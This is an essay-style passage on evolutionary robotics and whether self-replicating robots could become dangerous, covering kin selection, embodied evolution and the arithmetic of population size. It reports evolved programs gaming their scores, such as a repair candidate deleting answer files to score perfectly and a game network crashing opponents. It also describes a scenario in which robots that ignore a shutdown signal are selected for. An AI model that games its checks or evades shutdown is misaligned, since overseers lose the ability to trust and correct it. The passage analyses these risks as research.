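The program in Lausanne assigned robots to groups at random, so group members were no more closely related than any other robots. Groups of relatives should evolve differently. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested a rule by the biologist W. D. Hamilton, which predicts that selection will favour a costly act of help when

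rb > c

Here c is the fitness the helper loses and b is the fitness the recipient gains. The relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the same variants as the helper. It is 0 for a robot picked at random and 1 for an exact copy.

Suppose a robot in the mine can give some of its charge to another robot that has stopped. On average, the helper then makes 0.2 fewer copies of itself and the recipient makes 0.5 more. Selection favours helping if r, the relatedness between the two robots, is greater than 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. A variant that makes robots help exact copies of themselves (r = 1) will therefore spread, and one that makes them help strangers (r = 0) will become rarer, even though both kinds of help increase the total number of copies.

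An earlier experiment by the same researchers shows how this can affect behaviour. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes ten wheeled robots the size of sugar cubes pushing tokens towards a white wall. A robot could move a small token alone and got one unit of fitness for doing so. A large token needed at least two robots, and when it reached the wall, all ten got one unit each, including those that hadn't pushed.

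This gives an unrelated robot a reason to leave the large tokens to others, since it gets its unit either way and can meanwhile collect small tokens for itself. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, a review of such experiments, unrelated robots evolved to push small tokens, while related robots worked together on the large ones at a cost to their own fitness. When the arena contained only large tokens, robots could score only by cooperating, and they evolved to do so.

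In the later, quantitative study, Waibel and colleagues found that how altruistic their simulated foragers became depended on relatedness and on the costs and benefits of helping. The review counts this as a confirmation of Hamilton's rule. Robots suit such a test because researchers can set all three quantities, which is very difficult with animals. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, had to use years of field records to estimate what helping cost the birds, and they note that biologists have made relatively few tests of the rule. However, the robot researchers also decided what counted as a benefit, so their experiments support the logic of the rule but can't show how often helping would be worthwhile for robots in a real mine.

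*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes simulations in which a population of 100 robots evolved for 500 generations, with ten runs for each condition. Helping became common when each robot's partner was an exact copy of itself. When the partner was a random member of the population, the robots became efficient foragers and evolved to avoid helping, so they helped less often than they would have by accident. These robots had no memory and so couldn't return favours. More capable robots might cooperate better with random partners.

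Relatedness matters more for robots than for most animals because a factory can easily make thousands of exact copies. Hamilton's rule suggests that asexual reproduction may favor social behavior among the robot crabs in Dneprov's story, since each crab passes on nearly its whole design, although Schlock Value's review of the story, *Crabs Take Over the Island* (2021), suggests that it gives them no reason to become social. But relatives that stay together also compete for the same metal. Their shared design gains nothing if one crab helps its sister and that sister then takes metal from a third.

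Cooperation among robots wouldn't necessarily be good for people. The rule explains why robots might help others that carry the same variants, but it gives no reason to expect them to help a rival line of robots, or humans, who share no design file with them. A group of robots that shared power and spare parts could also be better at keeping everyone else away from the charging points.

### Competition without a score

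In the experiments described so far, researchers gave the robots points and copied the ones that scored well. Embodied evolution can work without scoring. It takes place in a group of robots while they operate, and the robots usually pass control programs to one another. Nicolas Bredeche, Jean-Marc Montanier, Wenguo Liu and Alan Winfield developed one of the simplest versions, an algorithm called mEDEA. Each robot runs one program and sends copies of it to any robot that comes near. After a set time, it deletes its own program, picks one at random from those it has received, and mutates it slightly. If it hasn't received any, it waits until another robot comes past.

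Some programs spread better than others, even though nobody compares them. A program that makes its robot drive around and meet others leaves many copies, while one that leaves its robot in a corner reaches no other robots and soon disappears. If the robots also have to recharge, a successful program must keep its robot running long enough to meet others. The robots themselves are the scarce resource, because each can run only one program at a time. Bredeche's team wrote the rules for copying and deleting programs, and tried the method in simulation and on 20 small physical robots.

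Wang, Phan and colleagues (2022), in *Robots as models of evolving systems*, added a resource that the robots could use up. They put 50 physical robots on a board of coloured lights about four metres square, where light stood for food. An overhead camera tracked the robots, and a computer gradually dimmed the board around each one. The light recovered slowly after the robot left. Each robot moved towards brighter areas, and therefore away from the areas dimmed around itself and other robots.

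The genome has only six genes, two each for red, green and blue. One bit in each gene turns it on or off, and seven more set how strongly the robot responds to that colour. A robot that can't get out of a dark patch "dies", meaning it stops and loses its genes. When a live robot meets a dead one, it copies half of its genome into the dead robot. Once a different robot has supplied a second half, the dead robot restarts as the offspring of both. In one recorded case, a robot came back to life after seven minutes and died again 24 minutes later.

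Wang and colleagues use this kind of rebirth because their robots can't build themselves from raw materials, and they cite Dneprov's story when explaining this. Their setup resembles the site with room for 1,000 robots, since no new robot can start until an old one has died. No person or score decides which robots reproduce, although the researchers wrote the rules for dying, mating and mutating. These robots reproduce by putting half their genes into an empty body, so the gift of genes isn't altruism in Hamilton's sense, although the researchers describe it as a form of altruism.

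Scarcity didn't reliably produce better foragers. The researchers tried a steady white board, a patch of light that changed colour at regular intervals, and a pattern that changed at random. On the steady board, a moderate mutation rate brought the robots close to extinction. With regular changes, the population needed both mutation and gene exchange to do well, but a wider range of mutation rates was dangerous. With random changes, the robots survived best without mutation under the settings the team chose. Genetic diversity also fell on the random board, and populations with less diversity had fewer survivors.

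This fits the sceptical argument better than the crabs do. A harsh environment may kill evolving robots before it makes them tougher, although people who fear such robots tend to assume they will toughen. A population of 50 has few variants, and if the environment changes before a useful one has spread, it may no longer help. Wang's robots also had very little room to improve because they had only three kinds of gene. A robot that could evolve a new way of finding food might have coped better.

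The number of robots was fixed in Wang's experiment, but a population that builds its own members can grow. Peterson, Srivastava and Prabhakar (2026), in *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution*, simulated this with four-legged robots modelled on geckos. Each run started with 30 robots in a world 25 metres square. Every robot started with 100 units of energy and lost five per generation, so it could live for at most 20 generations. Mating used another 10, 25 or 50 units and could happen only inside circular zones, each of which moved after a mating. A run ended when every robot had died or the population reached 100.

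The outcome depended heavily on the number of mating zones. With nine zones, every population died out. With 17, 85% of populations grew to the limit of 100. With 15, 45% died out and 55% reached the limit. The researchers estimate the tipping point at 14.7 zones. In another version, the robots steered towards their nearest neighbour and could mate with it if it was close enough. All of these populations reached the limit in fewer than ten generations.

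The robots in this study have no food to compete for. They lose energy at the same rate however many of them there are, so crowding doesn't make survival harder. If births exceed deaths, nothing in the energy rules restores the balance. Real scarcity would slow population growth, because each robot's share would shrink as the population grew. Without scarcity, the robots can either die out or multiply until something else stops them, which in this experiment was the researchers' limit.

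Peterson and colleagues then made robots in crowded places more likely to die. The chance of death rose from 1% per generation for an isolated robot to at most 11% in a dense crowd. About 97% of the populations now lasted for the full 100 generations, but the robots got worse at walking. Good walkers reached the crowded mating zones and often died there, while poor walkers avoided the crowds but found no mates. The researchers conclude that mediocre walkers did best.

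The "fitness" that declined was the walking score, and the mediocre walkers may have been the fittest robots in the biological sense. A simpler explanation for at least part of the decline is that the control programs mutated heavily, so walking would have got worse if selection had merely stopped favouring it. Either way, competition for space didn't produce the stronger and faster machines that Cookling hoped for.

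The population stayed stable without this decline only when a program kept the 30 best walkers in each generation, so the researchers' score again determined which robots survived. When the energy rules determined survival, the result depended heavily on chance. Near the tipping point, populations that started with the same number of robots and the same settings could disappear or more than triple.

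## How many robots and generations would it take?

Wang's experiment had 50 robots, and Peterson's simulated populations had at most 100. Sceptics often say that factories would have to make millions of robots a year before natural selection could make them dangerous. We can check whether that figure is about right using biologists' standard formulas for how quickly useful variants arise and spread.

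### What sets the speed of evolution

Four quantities matter most:

- Population size, N: the number of robots that could leave copies.
- The rate of useful variants, U: the chance that a new robot's design file contains a change that will lead to more copies.
- The advantage, s: how many more copies the variant leaves than other robots do. With s = 0.01, it leaves 1% more.
- Generation time: the average time between a robot's construction and the construction of its copies.

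If the population stays the same size, about NU useful variants appear in each generation, but most soon disappear by chance. A rockfall can crush a robot with a second battery as easily as one without, and while only one robot has the new design, a single accident can eliminate it.

To see how often a variant gets through this early period, suppose that the number of copies each robot leaves follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of random events) with an average of 1 + s. Let p be the chance that a new variant's line lasts. The line dies out only if the lines of all its copies die out, which gives

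1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

When s is small, p is about 2s. So a variant with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of lasting, and a population gains about 2sNU lasting improvements per generation.

Those improvements then need time to spread. As with the two robot variants that copied themselves at slightly different speeds, the ratio of new to old robots grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. For an improvement to spread from one robot to all but one, that ratio has to rise by a factor of about N², which takes roughly (2 ln N)/s generations.

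No self-copying robots exist yet, so nobody knows the values of U and s for them. As a starting point, we can assume U is one in a million and s is 0.01. A million robots then produce about one useful variant per generation, and one in 50 of those lasts, so the population gains a lasting improvement about every 50 generations. A thousand robots would take about 50,000 generations. The other rows below use a larger advantage or more frequent useful variants.

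| Robots (N) | Useful variants (U) | Advantage (s) | Generations between lasting improvements | Generations for one to spread | Years to spread, at five years per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 50 | 2,800 | 14,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 50,000 | 1,400 | 7,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 10% | 5 | 280 | 1,400 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a thousand | 1% | 50 | 1,400 | 7,000 |
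| 1,000 | 1 in a thousand | 10% | 5 | 140 | 700 |

How often improvements arise depends only on the product of the number of robots (N) and how common useful variants are (U). A thousand robots would produce improvements as often as a million if useful variants were a thousand times as common among them. When useful variants give a larger advantage, more of them survive and each one spreads faster.

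Generation time can matter more than any of this. If a generation takes five years, the million robots in the first row gain a lasting improvement every 250 years, and each improvement takes 2,800 generations, or 14,000 years, to spread. The faster of Lewontin's two bacteria, which divides every 20 minutes, would go through that many generations in about 39 days.

The calculation gives some support to people who count robots per year, because the number of lasting improvements that arise each year is yearly production times 2sU, whatever the generation time. But with the first row's values, a million robots a year would yield only one such improvement every 50 years. If blind mutations are this rarely useful and help this little, a threshold of millions of robots a year is too low.

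The formulas also overstate how fast large populations would improve. In the first row, about 55 improvements would be spreading at any moment. If each robot has only one parent, two improvements that arise in different lines can't combine, so one line eventually displaces the other, and the displaced line's improvement is lost. Robots that mix two parents' design files could keep both. In small populations, chance outweighs small advantages. In a population of 100, a variant with an advantage of 0.1% is only about 10% more likely to take over than a variant with no advantage.

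### Why experiments go so much faster

Evolving robots have improved within dozens of generations. The crawlers in the Cambridge "mother robot" experiment improved within ten generations of ten robots each. This doesn't contradict the formulas, because the crawlers were so simple that useful variants were common, and the experimenters selected very strongly among them.

In the Lausanne experiment on hidden food, for example, only the top 20% of 1,000 robots had offspring, so a robot in that group left five on average. If a mutant's descendants always ranked in the top fifth, they could number 125 after three generations and fill every breeding place after a fourth. This is an advantage of 400%, far outside the range where p = 2s holds.

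Selection can also be strong without people. A shutdown signal that stops nearly every robot gives an enormous advantage to one with a faulty receiver. Population growth also makes a new variant more likely to survive its early period. A variant with a 1% advantage has roughly a one in five chance if the population grows by 10% per generation, compared with one in 50 if the population stays the same size.

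### A hundred thousand physical trials

Laboratory searches run on a computer are also much larger than the Cambridge experiments. The roboticist Alan Winfield, who helped develop mEDEA, describes a typical one in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*. It tests 100 simulated robots in each of 1,000 generations, for a total of 100,000 trials, and takes an ordinary workstation about ten hours. It produces a control program with perhaps 100 artificial neurons.

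Doing the same search with physical robots would be much slower. In *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), language models designed small robots to cross obstacles such as steps, gaps and a rope, using standard brick-compatible parts, motors and one 3D-printed part. People then built 135 robots by hand and ran them on real courses, which took an estimated 240 hours.

The researchers measured the work on only one robot, which had 125 pieces. From this they allowed 43 seconds per piece, plus half an hour per robot and course for repairs, resetting and filming. Their estimate, which leaves out about 106 hours of 3D printing, comes to 1.8 hours per robot. At that rate, 100,000 robots would take about 178,000 hours. That is 20 years of work day and night at one workstation, or 85 years of 40-hour weeks.

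A thousand workstations could build and test 100,000 robots in about a week, but only if each generation had at least 1,000 robots. The search Winfield describes has 100 per generation, and each generation must finish its tests before the next can start. It would therefore use only 100 of the workstations at a time and take about 74 days. Adding workstations can offset the extra time needed for a larger population, but not for more generations.

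Even 74 days is not very long, and a company could afford a hundred workstations. Parts wouldn't be much of an obstacle either, since 100 such robots need only about 10,000 pieces, which the next generation can reuse. But the workers are people, who still build far better than robots do. The robots are also small and have no sensors. A machine that could dig ore and build another machine would take much longer to assemble and test.

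### The energy needed to evolve human-level intelligence

Winfield's paper is mainly about a more ambitious project, using artificial evolution to help bring about a "technological singularity", a runaway improvement of AI. Some writers on the singularity assume that artificial evolution could produce much of this improvement, but Winfield argues that it would use far too much energy.

The argument starts with the search just described, which uses about 9,000 kilojoules. The evolved program is roughly comparable to the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons and about 5,000 connections. A human brain has about 85 billion neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ connections. Winfield assumes that human-level AI would need similar complexity, while admitting that this is almost certainly not a safe assumption, and infers that simulating and testing one such creature could take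 10¹⁰ to 10¹² times as much energy. The total for a search is

E = gpe

where g is the number of generations, p the population size and e the energy for one creature.

In a 2014 Robohub article for a wider audience, *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?*, Winfield estimates e at around 10¹⁴ kilojoules, or 0.1 exajoules (EJ). He multiplies this by a million to account for populations, generations, failed runs and the other species that would have to evolve alongside. This gives 100,000 EJ, nearly 200 times the 539 EJ that humanity used in 2010.

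This estimate seems to count the population and the generations twice. The 9,000 kilojoules covered 100,000 trials, so one trial used only 90 joules. Scaling that up by 10¹⁰ gives about 10⁹ kilojoules. Reaching 10¹⁴ requires scaling up the energy of the whole search, which already includes the population and generations, so the factor of a million counts them again. Without the double counting, the total falls to about 0.9 EJ, or about 15 hours of world energy use in 2010. With the higher scaling factor of 10¹², it is 90 EJ, or two months.

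But the factor of a million is also much too small. It covers only ten searches of ordinary laboratory size, and nobody expects those to produce a human-level mind. Winfield's own table of natural evolution gives 750 million generations of 10,000 animals for the mammals alone. With that many trials, even the corrected figure for one creature brings the total to 6.75 million EJ, about 12,500 years of world energy use.

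So the figure of 200 years isn't very informative, though the conclusion that evolving such a mind from scratch would take an impractical amount of energy may well be right. Winfield also estimates the energy that natural evolution used to produce humans, with a lower bound of about 8,000 EJ and an upper bound of 5.7 trillion EJ. The lower bound also contains an arithmetic error, since the entries in the table multiply to about 800 EJ, but a factor of ten hardly matters when the bounds are this far apart.

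Winfield's assumption about the starting point matters more to whether robots could become dangerous. He asks what it would take for evolution to produce a human-level mind from almost nothing. Robots might do serious harm with much less than a human-level mind, and their intelligence wouldn't need to evolve from scratch if engineers had already built it by other means.

### How many robots people make

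Factories already make millions of robots a year, if household machines count. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025. The federation's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) shows that 97% of consumer robots sold in 2024 did domestic tasks. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, mostly for transport, hospitality and cleaning. These counts come from a sample of suppliers, so the true totals may be higher.

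There are fewer industrial robots, but they are more capable of making things. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025 and now use five million, according to the federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), which forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029.

Humanoids are still rare, and the counts differ widely. For 2025, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the federation's figure of 7,000 sales, which excludes consumer and military models. Many buyers wanted the robots for research or to collect training data. *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (People's Daily Online, 2026) gives the consultancy Omdia's figure of about 13,000.

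Production has grown quickly since then. For the first half of 2026, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) puts global humanoid shipments at 19,100, and The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) puts them at over 22,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a Chinese industry body's claim of more than 40,000 from China alone. Forecasts for the whole year include 50,000, 60,000 and 90,000.

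Suppose, unrealistically, that each of these robots had its own design file and could leave copies. The number of lasting improvements per year would then depend far more on U and s than on the kind of robot:

| Kind of robot | Made or sold in a year | Lasting improvements if U is 1 in a million and s is 1% | Lasting improvements if U is 1 in a thousand and s is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 34.2 million | One every 18 months | 6,800 a year |
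| Industrial | 600,000 | One every 83 years | 120 a year |
| Professional service | 250,000 | One every 200 years | 50 a year |
| Humanoid (lowest 2026 forecast) | 50,000 | One every 1,000 years | 10 a year |

The actual number is zero in every row because none of these robots makes copies of itself. People passed the sceptics' figure of millions a year long ago without any such evolution, so reaching that figure is not sufficient. It might still be necessary if useful variants really were as rare as one in a million.

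### Variants from language models

A random change to a design file is usually useless because it is unrelated to what the robot needs. A language model has learned a good deal of engineering from text, so it can propose changes that are much more likely to work. This raises U, and may also raise s if the changes are larger.

*RoboMorph* (Qiu, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) replaced random mutation with a language model. The program showed GPT-4o the three best robot designs so far and asked for a new one. It then trained a control program for each new design in simulation, measured how fast the robot moved, and kept the three best designs as examples for the next generation. Once started, the loop needed no human help. A run had 50 generations of 32 designs, or 1,600 in all.

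The best designs matched or beat those from an earlier method on the three kinds of terrain where the researchers could compare them. The earlier method had searched systematically through combinations of parts. This is a good result for so few generations. But the comparison was not with random mutation, so we can't tell from it how much the language model raised the rate of useful variants.

Nehme and colleagues compared four AI agents with random search and an evolutionary program. The agents ran on the language models Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. They solved 98% of the easiest obstacle tasks, 70% of the middle level and 48% of the hardest, including tasks for which they needed a 3D-printed part. Random search and the evolutionary program, each choosing from the full stock of parts, solved none with 30 simulations per task. With 300 simulations on the easiest tasks,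 they succeeded in three of 20 runs.

The test put evolution at a disadvantage. The evolutionary program had a population of only six, so 30 simulations gave it about five generations, and it would surely have done better with thousands. Still, the result shows that an agent can find a working design within 30 simulations, when blind search makes almost no progress. The strongest agent, Opus 5.5, needed a median of 8.5 simulations, and in 57% of its runs it succeeded with its first basic idea.

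The agents' success rates also give a rough idea of how high U could be. Small changes to a design improved on the best result so far about 7% of the time, and large changes about 12%. When robots that had worked in simulation failed on the easier two levels of the real course, the agents watched videos of the failures and redesigned them. People built 18 of the redesigned robots, and 14 crossed. We can't put these percentages straight into the formula, because crossing a bump isn't the same as leaving more copies, but they are far higher than one in a million.

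Trial and error still mattered. When the researchers asked language models for a design in one attempt, without feedback, even the best model solved only two of the 30 tasks. Language models have also been poor judges of designs. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Natural Selector for Embodied Soft Robot Design*, gave several models pairs of simulated soft robots and asked which would perform better. The most accurate model was right 69% of the time on easy pairs and 62% on hard ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Those models are now old, and their designs already made better starting points than random ones.

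The agents in *RoboBuilder* had more trouble when they had to design one robot for every obstacle. In the main test, no agent's all-purpose design crossed more than six of the ten easiest obstacles, because a body narrow enough for a bridge or light enough to hang from a rope does worse on other obstacles. The best design in follow-up experiments, some of which divided the work among specialised agents, crossed seven. A self-copying robot would have to find materials, move them, keep itself charged and build a successor, so improving one ability could easily make another worse.

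The agents were also solving problems that people had set. A language model makes variants more likely to be useful for the goal in its instructions. If the goal is to clean floors, it may produce better cleaners without making them better at copying themselves. It would speed up uncontrolled evolution mainly if someone asked it to design robots that spread, or if doing the task well also happened to lead to more copies.

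### Robots that learn and share

Learning can reduce the number of robots that evolution needs, because a new body doesn't have to come with a control program that already suits it. In *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots*, De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) evolved simulated robots made of up to 20 modules. The robots had 30 seconds to travel as far as possible over rough ground. Each robot had a single try in one version of the experiment, while in the other a learning algorithm used 30 tries to adjust how the robot's joints moved.

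With learning, populations of 200 went through 166 generations, or about 33,000 robots. Evolution without learning needed about 2,500 generations, or 500,000 robots, to catch up. Most of this advantage disappears if we count tries instead of robots, since each learning robot used 30 tries. The advantage could still be large for physical robots, because building a robot usually takes longer than testing it.

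The researchers also took robots that had evolved for 166 generations without learning and gave each one 500 tries to learn. In populations where the best robots had survived from one generation to the next, this raised the average best score from 8.8 to 11.1, compared with 12.8 for populations that had learned all along. Many of the evolved bodies were therefore better than their earlier scores suggested, because those scores, on which selection was based, came from running the bodies with poor control programs.

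Robots can also share what they learn without reproducing. In a Xinhua news agency report republished by People's Daily Online, Luo Jianlan, chief scientist of the humanoid maker AgiBot, says that more robots in use provide more real-world data for training better models. A company could train a better control program on data from a million robots and send it to all of them overnight. Natural selection would have needed 2,800 generations to spread the same improvement.

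This makes the fleet improve much faster, but like the nightly updates in the mine, it leaves few differences within the fleet for natural selection to act on. Selection could still act between fleets if some companies or factories grew and others failed, but N would then be the number of fleets. With five fleets, a 1% advantage would raise one fleet's chance of becoming the ancestor of all later ones from 20% to only about 21%.

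Robots could instead share programs without a central owner. If a million robots exchanged programs when they met, as in mEDEA, and each took on a new one every hour, 2,800 generations would take less than four months, and nobody would have to build more robots. Their bodies would stay the same, so they could evolve new behaviour but not new hardware, such as a second battery. Robot makers don't normally let their products exchange programs this way and would have little reason to allow it without checks.

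### Does any threshold survive?

The number of robots needed also depends on how much they have to evolve before they become dangerous. Winfield's robots would start with almost nothing, so improvements would have to build on one another for a very long time. A robot that already runs a capable AI might need only one or two changes.

Suppose that one design file in 10,000 has a fault that makes the robot ignore a shutdown signal. The chance that at least one robot has the fault is about 10% among 1,000 robots, 63% among 10,000, and more than 99% among 50,000. If people shut down all the others and the remaining robot can still build copies, every later robot will have the fault. This takes one round of selection and no new mutation. If the fault rate were one in a hundred, a few hundred robots would probably include one with the fault.

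I don't think any single number survives this.

 

The sceptics are right about robots that mutate blindly, improve by about 1% at a time and take years to reproduce. Even tens of millions of them a year would change very slowly. But with the 50,000 humanoids that forecasters expect for 2026, the rate could be one lasting improvement in a thousand years or ten a year, depending on where the variants come from and how much they help. Sceptics who want to keep the premise would do better to stop relying on the number of robots and argue that robots able to design useful variants of themselves, and pass them on without a person's approval, are still a long way off.

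## Does evolution in a simulated world select for acting in the real one?

In simulation, an ordinary computer can complete in about ten hours a search that would take one workstation 20 years of building and testing physical robots. If simulated evolution could produce machines that pursue goals in the real world, it would matter much less that robots can't yet build robots. Sceptics say it can't, because what a program would do outside the simulation doesn't affect how many copies it leaves inside.

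### The argument in terms of copies

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from researchers, gives the example of a robot with legs. A computer measures how far the robot walks under each control program before it falls, and breeds new programs from those that took it farthest.

Suppose the robot is simulated, and one of the programs also contains a routine that would send a physical robot back to its charger when the battery ran low. The simulated robot has no battery, so the routine never runs. Programs with and without the routine leave equally many copies because they make the robot walk equally far. In Price's equation, the covariance between relative fitness and having the routine is zero, so selection does not spread the routine.

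Selection doesn't preserve the routine either. If one copy in 100 loses it to a mutation, and mutations almost never restore it, the share of programs with the routine halves about every 69 generations. After 500 generations, less than 1% of the original share is left.

Bacteria also lose abilities they don't use. In an experiment described in Scientific American, researchers at Michigan State University kept 12 strains of *E. coli* on glucose alone. After 20,000 generations, the strains had lost their ability to process other sugars. The results suggested that dropping an unused function frees energy for useful ones. Biologists have also found evidence that harmful mutations simply build up in unused genes because nothing selects against them. Either process could remove the charger routine.

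So the sceptics are right about traits that are useful only outside the simulation. But some traits are useful in both places, and others tend to come along with traits that are useful inside. Take ten walkers in a simulation with gusts of wind. Five of them are steady and leave 1.2 copies each, while the five unsteady ones leave 0.8. Suppose that four of the steady walkers could also cross real gravel, but only one of the unsteady ones could. In the next generation, the share that could cross gravel is

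(4 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.8)/10 = 0.56

It has risen from 50% to 56%, although the simulation contains no gravel and nobody tested for it. Feathers may have a similar history. Lehman and colleagues mention a leading theory that feathers first evolved in dinosaurs to regulate temperature and only later became useful for flight.

The sceptical argument therefore doesn't rule out that simulated evolution could produce something that works in the real world. It does imply that any such ability would be a by-product, so we should look at what the simulation rewards to guess which by-products are likely.

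### Creatures that fitted their own worlds

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved creatures made of jointed blocks, whose bodies and control networks changed together. Each population had about 300 creatures and evolved for 50 to 100 generations. Some paddled with flippers or wound through the water like snakes, and others shuffled, crawled or hopped on land. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes a video in which some also compete for control of a green cube.

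Sims first scored the land creatures on their average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like movements. Instead, the creatures became tall and stiff and fell over, which gave them a high speed for a short time. Some added a somersault. Sims had to let every creature collapse before measuring its speed.

The same thing happens with far more detailed bodies. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ECo-MoE*, evolved simulated robots with jointed skeletons inside soft tissue, on a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 cubes. When the score counted only distance travelled on flat ground, the whole population evolved into "snakes", which are fast and easy to control. When the score also penalised robots whose bodies sank too low, more varied designs evolved. Legs were possible in both cases, but on flat ground they didn't help enough to be selected.

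Sims and Wang's team decided what to reward, but the biologist Thomas Ray wanted evolution without a score. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a virtual computer (one that software imitates on a real computer) whose memory held 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one 80-instruction program that only copied itself. The copies competed for processor time and memory, which took the place of energy and space. Once the memory was 80% full, the system began to delete programs, mostly old ones and ones that made many errors. Mutations came from random changes in memory and from copying mistakes.

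In Tierra, parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions run. One kind needs only a single mutation to arise. A program measures its length by finding a marker at its end, and the mutation makes a marker halfway through look like the end marker. The program then copies only its first 45 instructions, and its offspring has no copying routine. But Tierra lets programs run one another's code, so the offspring can reproduce by using a neighbour's routine.

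Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to these parasites, and new parasites evolved that got around it. Programs that Ray calls hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite tried to use a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite took over the parasite's processor and used it to copy itself. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. Later programs could reproduce only in groups, and cheats evolved that exploited the groups.

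This is natural selection in the full sense, since no one chose the winners, either directly or by a score. The resulting programs are also adapted to Tierra in every detail. The original program needs 813 steps to make a copy, or about ten for each of its instructions. If every program gets the same processor time, adding eight instructions useful only outside Tierra would slow copying by about 10%, so selection would remove them. The same applies to Avida, a later system of this kind. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* lists extra genetic material among the things that slow an organism's reproduction.

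According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993. Its digital organisms copy themselves, and researchers can reward a computation such as adding two numbers with extra processor time, which lets the organisms copy faster. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes an experiment in which organisms could use nine logic functions to take up resources. A parasite could infect an organism by performing the same function as it did, and then took some of its processor time. This coevolution produced complex traits, but they were still ways of performing logic functions in Avida.

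One reason is that these worlds contain very little. The setting is often something like a flat grid with scattered resources that renew by a fixed rule (Stepney, 2025, *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*). An organism could adapt perfectly to such a world without ever responding to anything like a door, a person or a power cable. Stepney also finds that nobody has yet produced virtual life that fully maintains itself, pursues its own goals and keeps adapting in new ways.

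Ray also used a virtual computer because he worried that programs evolving in a real computer's code could turn into viruses or worms that would be hard to remove. Inside Tierra, he argued, they are "nothing more than data on a real computer", and no more dangerous than a text file. This protection comes from limits on what the programs can reach, so it would work just as well if they had evolved a very strong tendency to spread.

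### The reality gap

Robot simulators are built to imitate the real world, so we might expect more to carry over from them than from Tierra. But the imitation is never exact. Nitschke and Eiben call the resulting difference between simulated and real behaviour the "reality gap" and consider it inevitable. Two of GOLEM's three printed robots, for example, covered less than 40% of the distance they had covered in simulation.

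Selection widens the gap between simulation and reality, because the highest-scoring designs tend to be those that benefit most from the simulator's mistakes. Suppose a robot's simulated distance is its real distance plus an error, and the two vary independently, each with a standard deviation of one metre. The robot that scores best out of 100 in the simulator will be about 3.5 metres above average there but only about 1.8 metres above average in reality, because the rest was error.

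This calculation assumes that the errors are random. A flaw that robots can exploit repeatedly does more damage, because selection can build on it. Lehman and colleagues describe soft simulated robots that evolved to have very few cells. The simulator treated small bodies as more stable, so it calculated their movements in larger time steps. Between steps, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground, and the simulator then pushed them out again. This push gave the robots energy that a physical copy would not have received, and it made them vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

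In another case, the engineer Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared suspiciously fast. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft or the pilot. The same software could have been disastrous in a real landing, even though it had not evolved any tendency to harm people.

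### Flaws that lead out of the simulation

The robots that sank into the floor exploited an error in simulated physics, but other programs have exploited the real computer running them. The sceptical argument is weaker in those cases.

In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on a board without edges. One student evolved a neural network that could place a piece extremely far from the others. When it did, opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, so the network won by forfeit. Networks that won were copied more, so selection favoured the move because it crashed other programs on a real computer.

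A second case involves GenProg, software that repairs faulty programs by evolution. Researchers scored each candidate by comparing its output with the correct answers, which they kept in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores although they still didn't work. One had deleted the files, and the scoring program gave full marks when there was nothing to compare.

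The files were real, so this candidate did act outside the program it was supposed to repair. But deleting them also gave all its rivals perfect scores, and an action that raises every score equally doesn't make the variant responsible more common. The deletion shows that an evolving program can do unexpected damage, but it isn't clear that selection favoured the tendency to delete files. In the board game, by contrast, only the network that made the distant move benefited from it.

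These cases suggest a better version of the sceptics' claim, which is that selection can favour effects in the real world only if they help a variant leave more copies. A simulation prevents this only to the extent that it stops real-world effects from influencing copying, and people who build simulations often don't know every route by which they could do so.

### A circuit that used its chip

In an experiment by the computer scientist Adrian Thompson, real physics did affect the score. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he evolved a circuit on a chip that a computer could rewire. The genotype was a string of 1,800 bits that set up 100 cells in one corner of the chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one by switching its output between two voltages.

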